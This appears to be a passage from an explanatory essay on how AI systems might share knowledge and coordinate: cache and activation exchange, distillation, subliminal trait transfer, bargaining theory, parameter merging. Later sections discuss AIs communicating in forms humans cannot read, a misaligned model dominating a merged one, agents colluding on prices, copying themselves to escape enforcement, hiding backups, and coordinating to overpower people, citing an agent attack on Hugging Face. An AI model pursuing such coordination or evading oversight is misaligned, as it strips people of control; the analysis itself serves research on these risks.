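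Developers have several reasons to keep the weights fixed. New training can overwrite what a network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on conversations could also pass one customer's private information to another customer's instance. Safety tests apply to the version tested, so a model that changed every hour would need constant retesting.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and his former student Khurram Javed hope to remove the technical obstacle. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. On Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* page, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can go on learning. The main published tests, from 2024, dealt mostly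 with a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so the claim about forgetting still needs evidence.

Companies can already update the models in narrow products frequently. In 2025, the software company Cursor described training its code-completion model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. That is much faster than the months it takes to get a new chatbot, but still far from instant. For now, if one deployed instance discovers something at noon and another needs it at one o'clock, the first has to pass it on as text or through the instances' internal states.

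### How much each channel can carry

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, called an activation, which represents the information the model has computed so far about that token in its context. Each layer also computes two other lists for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. The model stores the keys and values in the attention cache, or KV cache, to avoid computing them again.

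The cache is large. For a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of width 128, each token needs

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 numbers

where the 2 is for the key and the value. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, that is 327,680 bytes per token, about 150,000 times the 17.6 bits that the token itself can carry.

Suppose such a model has 70 billion parameters and activations of 8,192 numbers, and one instance wants to pass on a 500-token passage:

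| What it sends | Size in bits | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 3 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 8,800 | 0.09 ms | 0.003 ms |
| The activation of one token, after one layer | 131,072 | 1.3 ms | 0.04 ms |
| The cache for the whole passage | 1.3 billion | 13 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| All the model's parameters | 1.1 trillion | 3.1 hours | 6.2 minutes |

These times don't include writing the passage, which takes five seconds for a model that produces 100 tokens per second. Writing and sending the text would be quicker than sending the cache on the slower link, but much slower on the faster one.

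The text figure is also an upper limit, because real text is partly predictable. In the DiLoCo experiments, the data-parallel model had a perplexity of 17.5, so each token carried about 4.1 bits of information (log₂ 17.5) for that model on average.

As with weight updates, most of the bits in a cache are redundant. The text and the parameters determine the cache, so another instance with the same parameters could recreate it by reading the same text. Receiving the cache would save that instance some computation but give it no new information. A receiver learns something new from a cache only if the sender had read something else beforehand, or has different parameters and so interprets the text differently.

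In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how much a cache retains from earlier reading. They gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly this way, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept their cache. The question's part of the cache therefore retained nearly four-fifths of the benefit of the examples.

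### Models that exchange internal states

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) copy an activation from one model directly into another. In one of their games, instance A is given a sentence such as "Maria is at the Eiffel Tower", and instance B has to name the country Maria is in. A program pauses B partway through its layers, replaces the activation of B's last token with A's, and lets B continue.

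Passing an activation from instance A to instance B worked almost as well as giving one instance both prompts, and better than having A send B a message. Replacing B's activation with A's worked better than adding or averaging the two, probably because the replacement was still the kind of activation B normally produces. Across two games and seven sets of reasoning questions, activations beat text by up to 27% while using less than a quarter of the computation.

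Ramesh and Li argue that a model's middle layers often contain more useful information than its output text, because the last layers discard whatever doesn't help to predict the next word. They even claim that one transfer gives B all the information A has about its prompt. That is plausible for a single sentence about the Eiffel Tower but much less so for a long contract, because an activation is the same size however long the prompt is.

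In the games, both instances had the same parameters, so a given activation meant the same thing in both. Two different models may represent the same idea with very different numbers. For such pairs, Ramesh and Li propose a table of weights that converts one model's activations into the form the other uses. Engineers would have to train this table once for each pair of models, on ordinary text.

Fu and colleagues built a more elaborate translator for caches. Both models read the question, and a small extra network, the fuser, combines their caches without changing either model. The fuser has to match tokens, because the models may split the same text differently. It also has to match layers, because one model may have more than the other. It learns which of the receiver's layers benefit from the other model's cache and leaves the rest alone.

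On four sets of exam-style questions, the combined caches scored 3.1 to 5.4% higher on average than the same pairs of models did when one wrote an analysis for the other. The exchange was also 2.5 times faster on average. For one pair of very small models, the times were:

| | Exchange by text | Exchange by cache |
|---|---|---|
| First model reads the question | 21 ms | 20 ms |
| First model writes its analysis | 1,312 ms | – |
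| Fuser combines the caches | – | 90 ms |
| Second model reads | 32 ms | 27 ms |
| Second model answers | 231 ms | 308 ms |
| Total | 1,596 ms | 445 ms |

Nearly all the saving comes from skipping the written analysis. The tests ran on a single chip, so they don't include the time needed to send a cache over a network. For the 170-token question, the 80-layer model described above would produce a cache of about 450 million bits, which would take 0.15 seconds to send at 3 Gbit per second and 4.5 seconds at 100 Mbit per second. Cache exchange therefore works best between models in the same data centre.

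Some newer methods work without a trained translator. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the two models' caches in fixed proportions. The second model did better with the blended cache than alone, and in some pairs it also did better than the first model alone. This is slightly surprising, because Fu and colleagues found that the raw caches of two Qwen3 models were far apart, though they judged this from a type of plot that shows clusters more reliably than distances. The method needs caches of the same dimensions, and the tests used only Qwen3 models, which also split text into the same tokens.

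Jiaru Zou and colleagues extended the idea to whole teams in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Each agent thinks in activations instead of words and passes its cache to the next, and only the last agent writes an answer. These teams were about four times faster than teams that communicated in text and wrote 71 to 84% fewer tokens, with accuracy up to 14.6% higher. Here too, the agents needed matching internal states.

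All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, mostly on questions with short answers. They show that writing is often the slowest part of an exchange and that models can sometimes skip it. When they do, people can no longer follow the conversation. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack partly because the agents had left 70,000 written messages and files, which are much easier to interpret than 70,000 caches would be.

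### Learning from another model's outputs

Two models whose parameters and internal states don't match can still teach each other through examples. In distillation, a student model trains to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015.

The teacher can supply more than its answers. Suppose it reads "The rash is probably" and gives "viral" a probability of 60% and "allergic" 35%. If the student sees only the word "viral", it learns the teacher's first choice. If it sees the probabilities, it also learns that an allergy was a serious possibility. The student then trains to reduce

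loss = −Σ p_i × log q_i

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A full list of 200,000 probabilities at 16 bits each is 3.2 million bits per token, although most of the probabilities are close to zero and engineers can leave them out.

Written outputs alone can transfer skills between models whose weights can't be averaged because they differ in size. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 examples, mostly with the help of its R1 model, and trained several smaller models from other developers on them. One with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion.

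Hinton calls learning by imitation "a slow and painful process". He was writing about analogue computers, whose knowledge depends on the quirks of each machine, but he makes the same point about people. For digital models, imitation is slower than averaging weights because the student has to train on every example. However, a student running on many chips can train on thousands of examples at once, so even unrelated models can teach each other much faster than people can.

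### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no apparent connection to that trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answers that weren't plain numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

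Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, the student sometimes gave malicious advice too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on a common starting point and mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A simplified network shows why. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its parameters to a = 1 and b = 2, so its output on number tasks becomes 3. A student that also starts with both at 0 and learns to produce 3 will raise them equally, to 1.5 each. Its preference for owls rises from 0 to 1.5, although nobody trained it on owls.

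Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher is a slightly changed copy of the student, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher overall, and will usually move it closer. This doesn't guarantee that every trait passes on. If the student has a different starting point, its parameters that produce numbers may be unrelated to owls, so imitation doesn't have this side effect.

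When the researchers put the numbers in a model's context instead of training the model on them, the trait didn't pass on. Two deployed instances with fixed weights therefore can't influence each other in this way. But developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, and related models may then come to share preferences that nobody chose and no reader could find in the data.

### How parameters, beliefs and goals come apart

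A channel that aligns two systems' parameters or beliefs may not align their goals. In Ramesh and Li's game, the two instances had the same weights but different contexts, and a six-word sentence contained all the information instance B needed.

Systems with different weights can also hold the same belief. Two companies' weather models may both put the chance of rain at 70%, one because of air pressure and the other because of satellite pictures. They can confirm that they agree by exchanging a few bits. If they then receive a report that the satellite was faulty, the second might drop to 50% while the first stays at 70%. To agree on the next question too, they would have to share reasons or evidence along with the number.

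Systems that share beliefs can still have conflicting goals. Two chess programs may both give White an 80% chance of winning, but one still plays to win as White and the other as Black. If they exchanged their plans, each would only learn how to beat the other. Each would also have a reason to send false information, so the results on conversation between Bayesians, which assume honest reports, may not hold.

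Copies of one model may work for rivals. Suppose two firms use instances of the same model to bid for the same building, and one firm's limit is £5 million while the other's is £6 million. The instances could exchange caches without translation, which would be the fastest way for them to communicate. But the firm with the higher limit might then learn that it can win with a bid just over £5 million, so the other firm would have good reason to forbid the exchange.

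Rival copies may coordinate even without a communication channel. Each can predict the other's choice by working out what it would do in the same position, and the prediction will often be right because both have the same habits. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude and they could see only each other's past prices. Identical weights may not be the main reason, since much simpler pricing programs that learned separately have also raised prices above the competitive level in simulations.

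## Agreeing on goals: bargaining, merging and checking

Agents with identical beliefs can still conflict, like the two chess programs that agree on White's chances but play for opposite sides. Suppose two firms share a computing cluster, and each firm's AI agent wants the machines tonight. Even if the agents pool all their evidence and agree on how long every job will take and what it will earn, both will still want the machines.

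Economists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two agents, A and B, each get a utility of 30 from the whole cluster, 20 from half of it (because each would run its most urgent jobs first) and 0 from none of it.

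### Merging instead of trading

In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two such AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and staff may pursue their own interests at the owners' expense.

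Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this drawback by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing over all their information and assets to it. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

He argued that if merging is that easy, any society of AIs might voluntarily combine into a single agent. AIs that could not merge but could modify themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function and have a trusted third party check that they had done so. This process could stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

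Hanson argued that people living among far more capable robots would be like retirees choosing a country, who mostly need its citizens to obey the law and respect property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws, those laws would also protect people. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves.

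His second point was that corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them, apparently couldn't merge with AIs that refuse human control, because the merged system couldn't both accept and refuse shutdown. If merging gives AIs a large advantage, corrigible ones could lose out to those that are free to merge.

Dai's proposal requires the AIs to choose a bargain, make sure everyone keeps to it, and verify the actual goals of the other side and the new AI.

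### Choosing a bargain

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. Leaving the cluster idle is not Pareto-optimal, but giving all of it to A is. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the classic argument for combining utilities by weighted addition. When the parties have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

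w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

for some weight w between 0 and 1.

To see why, draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are its two expected utilities. The successor can also choose between policies at random, so the points fill a shape without dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge. At every point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and its slope gives the weights.

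In the cluster example, giving everything to A is worth 30w, giving everything to B is worth 30(1 − w), and splitting the cluster is worth 20 whatever w is. The successor therefore splits the cluster when w is between one third and two thirds.

The theorem doesn't determine w, so the agents still have to bargain over it. They can't just choose equal weights, because the units of utility are arbitrary. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would make the same choices as before, but a successor with equal weights would now give A the whole cluster.

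Sometimes no weight gives the right answer. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and each one's utility is the number of dollars it gets. If w is slightly above one half, A gets everything. If w is exactly one half, every division has the same weighted total, so the successor has no reason to prefer an even split. Participants in the forum debate about Dai's idea have suggested bargaining over the odds of a lottery instead, such as a coin toss to decide whose utility counts for more.

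In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties choose the deal with the highest product of gains, where a gain is what a party gets beyond its result without a deal. If both get nothing without a deal, his rule divides the $100 equally. But suppose A can threaten to cost B $40 if they don't agree. When A gets x dollars, the product of gains is x × (100 − x + 40), which is highest at x = 70, so A gets $20 more than it would without the threat. A computer can apply a rule like this in microseconds, but the rule doesn't settle which threats should count. One participant in the debate called the line between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem.

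Private information makes bargaining even harder. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under general conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller will make every sale that could benefit both, if each privately knows what the item is worth to them. A seller who hides their low minimum price may get a better deal, but sometimes loses the sale. Two AIs that could prove their utility functions to each other would avoid this problem, which may be a bigger advantage than the speed of their messages.

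### When the parties expect different things

Fixed weights no longer work if the parties have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a cake whose colour nobody cares about. The same reasoning applies to the computing cluster.

Suppose A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.2. Rain doesn't affect the value of the cluster. The agents could tell their successor to split the cluster, which gives each a utility of 20. Or they could tell it to wait until tomorrow and give the whole cluster, worth 30 to either agent, to A if it rains and to B if it stays dry. A expects a utility of 0.8 × 30 = 24 from this plan. B also expects 24, because it thinks dry weather is 80% likely, so both prefer the plan to the split.

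A successor with fixed weights can't carry out this plan, since the weather doesn't change what the cluster is worth to either agent. It would choose the same option in both kinds of weather, whether that is giving the whole cluster to A, splitting it, or giving it all to B. If two options tied, it could choose between them according to the weather, but that still wouldn't give both agents 24.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal successor must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the successor then observed. If A and B start with equal weights and it rains, the calculation is:

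A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

B: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.8 and 0.2. Giving the whole cluster to A is now worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is more than the 20 from splitting it. The successor therefore gives the cluster to A, as the plan requires.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each party's interests count. If both agents repeat their forecasts every day, each rainy day multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by four. After two rainy days the weights are 0.94 and 0.06, and after ten the ratio is about a million to one. A confident agent with a poor model of the world could lose almost all its influence over the successor in under two weeks.

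The successor must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. Dai's post had instead suggested averaging the two sets of beliefs and, separately, the two utility functions. With equal weights, that successor would put the chance of rain at 50% and split the cluster, which both agents consider worse than the bet.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Ideal Bayesians with a common prior would talk until they agreed, and their weights would then stay fixed. So copies of one model might be able to merge on nearly constant terms, while models from different developers would be betting on every difference in their beliefs.

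*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, explains the motivation with two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI together. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may rush to build its own and spend less time on safety. A contract that lets each side bet on its own beliefs looks better to both at the start. But once it has rained, B has lost its bet and has a strong reason to back out. Critch and Russell say such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

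### What strategic agreement costs in bits

Agents that don't merge can look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, Hart and Mansour (2007) asked how many bits agents must exchange to find one if each starts out knowing only its own payoffs.

Suppose n agents, split into two teams, each choose between two actions, so there are 2^n possible combinations. Each team has a private list of the combinations it likes. If the actual combination is on a team's list, everyone in that team gets the highest possible payoff. If it isn't, two members of the team play a game in which one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them will always want to switch.

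A combination is therefore stable only if it is on both lists. To find out whether the lists have anything in common, the teams may have to exchange on the order of 2^n bits, a standard result in communication complexity. These are the times to send that many bits over a link of 100 million bits per second, leaving out constants:

| Agents | Bits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 ms |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 11 seconds |
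| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 130 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 400 trillion years |

This is a different kind of obstacle from those in Nayebi's bounds, where the number of bits the agents must exchange rises only with the square of the group's size. Hart and Mansour also give a simple way of drawing payoffs at random for which the expected number of bits is exponential too, so the difficult cases aren't all oddities.

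In these games, each agent chooses one definite action, and a stable combination may not exist. An equilibrium always exists if agents may choose at random, with probabilities such as 30% and 70%. Hart and Mansour found that the communication needed is exponential here as well, but partly because the probabilities in their examples took so many digits to write down. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) showed that the exponential growth doesn't depend on such long probabilities. Agents may need a number of rounds exponential in n even if they accept an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching.

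Correlated equilibrium is much easier to reach. A shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and each does best by following its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights do this for drivers at a junction. In Hart and Mansour's procedure, all the agents run the same algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a set of strategies. Each agent announces only its expected payoff from that set, and the algorithm uses these payoffs to choose the next one. The number of bits they exchange grows as a power of the number of agents, n, instead of exponentially, but the procedure relies on agents reporting their payoffs honestly.

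Two agents with many options can also exchange fewer bits by using a shared signal, as in a correlated equilibrium. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a procedure for reaching an approximate correlated equilibrium in which the number of bits grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of options. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. For approximate Nash equilibria, the number of bits must grow as a power of the number of options itself, according to *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)* (Babichenko, 2019).

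The same limits apply to agents that never send messages and learn only from each other's past actions, like the pricing agents. Babichenko explains that such agents need as many rounds as talking agents need bits, up to a logarithmic factor.

Merging doesn't avoid the worst case, because a successor that had to maximise the two teams' total payoff would also have to find out whether their lists overlap. But real problems usually have more structure, which reduces the communication needed. Suppose each of 100 agents is affected only by its own choice and those of three others. Each agent's payoffs are then 16 numbers, and all 100 agents can describe theirs in about 26,000 bits, which takes a quarter of a millisecond to send.

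An agreement that takes little communication may still be a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other agent does, so a shared signal can't lead them to cooperate without some way to make a promise binding.

### Does averaging parameters average goals?

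Two neural networks have no written utility functions to add together, but engineers can average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tested whether this also blends what the networks aim for. They took one language model, LLaMA-7b, and trained separate copies by reinforcement learning on different rewards. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then mixed the parameters:

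θ = (1 − λ) × θ_1 + λ × θ_2

Sliding λ from 0 to 1 moved the model smoothly from one aim to the other. The mixtures scored better than a straight line between the two originals would predict, so at λ = 0.5 a mixture kept more than half of what each copy had gained on its own reward. The mixtures also scored close to models that Rame and colleagues had trained directly on a weighted sum of the rewards. Direct training needs a new run for every weighting, whereas averaging needs one run per reward.

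This looks like a practical version of Dai's merger, but it depends on a shared starting point. Rame and colleagues expect it to fail for networks trained from scratch. *LEMUR* (2026) reports such a failure with a simulated running robot. Two controllers started from the same untrained network and learned from teachers with similar goals, one weighting two objectives 60:40 and the other 40:60. Even so, no mixture of the two controllers was an adequate compromise.

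Averaging can also miss the best compromise even when the averaged model works well. In the earlier example of two copies whose errors were lowest at 0 and 10, the average was 5, but the best joint value was 9. Averaging takes into account where each copy's error is lowest, but not how much each copy loses by moving away from that point. *Bone Soups* (2025) gives a similar example with two rewards. The average of the two solutions is (2, 0), while the point that maximises the average reward is (2, −0.6). Training each model on a blend of the rewards before averaging gives (2, −0.58), which is closer to that point. But the parties must then share their rewards before training, so they can no longer train in private and merge afterwards.

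Finished models may not contain enough information for a good compromise. Suppose one model always gives answer X and another always gives Y, while a third answer, Z, is a close second for both. Neither model ever produces Z, so their outputs don't show that it would suit both. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, and some penalties prevent it from ruling out any answer completely. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves that without a penalty of this kind, any rule for combining the models can fall short of the best compromise by an arbitrarily large amount. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that averaging the models' parameters can miss the Pareto-optimal policies even with the most common penalty, reverse KL divergence.

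These theorems show that bad cases exist, but averaging often does fairly well in practice. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared averaged models with ones trained directly for each balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The mean combined gap in the two scores was 1.14 for averaging and 1.69 for picking the nearest model from a closely spaced set. But averaging did badly when helpfulness had a weight of 0.9, and the comparison used only one training run per model.

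The worst problem for two AIs that don't trust each other is that one could agree to average their parameters equally and still have much less influence than the other on how the merged model behaves. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes 2024 experiments in which Hammoud and colleagues merged safe models with a misaligned one. The misaligned model could dominate the merged model's behavior on safety tests, while the merged model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

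### Enforcing a deal and checking the other side

A thought experiment from the forum debate shows why enforcement matters. Suppose countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with a probability of 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. If they could make binding agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, and each would save $1 trillion. Without binding agreements, A can still go to war if it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B is better off refusing the die, and the countries fight even though they agree on the facts.

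Program equilibrium is an ideal case in which enforcing an agreement takes no extra effort, because a single exchange of code serves as a binding contract. In a version that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

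Comparing text fails if the other program does the same thing with different code. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. This works for some simple programs, but no method can predict what every possible program will do.

Copies of one model could compare their parameters quickly by exchanging a fingerprint of a few hundred bits. However, an agent can send the right fingerprint while running a different model. Even if the parameters match, the copies may have different instructions in their contexts, for example when they serve rival clients.

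Dai proposed that both sides build the successor together, so that neither has to trust the other's account of itself. With neural networks, the parties could watch the training and inspect all the code, but they couldn't yet confirm that the finished network pursues the reward they agreed on. The experiments on subliminal learning also suggest that one party could pass on its own preferences through innocent-looking training data. The plan also requires both AIs to hand over everything they have to the successor, and either could keep a hidden backup.

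### Will AI systems coordinate well?

Critics in online discussions of Dai's posts have disputed several of his assumptions, most often by objecting that AIs may have no explicit utility functions. Today's language models have none that an engineer could copy out and add to another model's. If an AI's goals are spread throughout its network, the idea of merging two AIs' utility functions may be no more useful than the idea of merging two people's.

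Dai's defenders answer that the AIs wouldn't need a formula. The AIs might isolate the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those evaluations. They could also negotiate in ordinary language and build a successor with compromise values. Some defenders also expect AIs with clearly separated goals to outcompete others in the long run, because only they could merge. This last argument assumes that merging is a large advantage and that separating the goals has few drawbacks, but there is no evidence yet for either assumption.

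Critics also doubt that AIs can read each other's aims. One compares AIs inspecting each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. An AI could instead copy the other and run it in test situations, but the copy might notice the test and change its behaviour. Dai's side replies more generally that engineers can try many more designs than evolution could. Some of those designs should be easier to verify than human minds, and competition would favour them. That is plausible over the long run, but the argument includes no estimate of when it would happen.

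Cheating may also be easier for software. The police can physically find a person who breaks a contract, but a program might copy itself to another country and keep operating. AIs could also vary much more than people in how they think, which would make them harder to predict. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but people are alike too and still fight. Another participant asked what billions of copies of the same brilliant scientist would do if they decided they should be in charge. One critic replied that most would probably end up working for some group of people, such as the people who created them.

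Another objection is that AIs will become very good at coordinating, but only gradually. People would then see groups of AIs acting together increasingly well and could respond before the groups became too powerful. AIs would probably take over most decisions while they were only somewhat better than people at coordinating, and at that stage laws, trade and compromise would still serve the AIs better than conflict. Dai's defenders point out that gradual growth can still end with AIs acting as one agent.

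It is also unclear how much coordination AIs would need to overpower people. Participants in the debate mention Cortés and Pizarro, whose forces conquered empires in the Americas while Spaniards were fighting one another. Hundreds of agents worked on the same attack on Hugging Face without having merged or signed any binding agreement.
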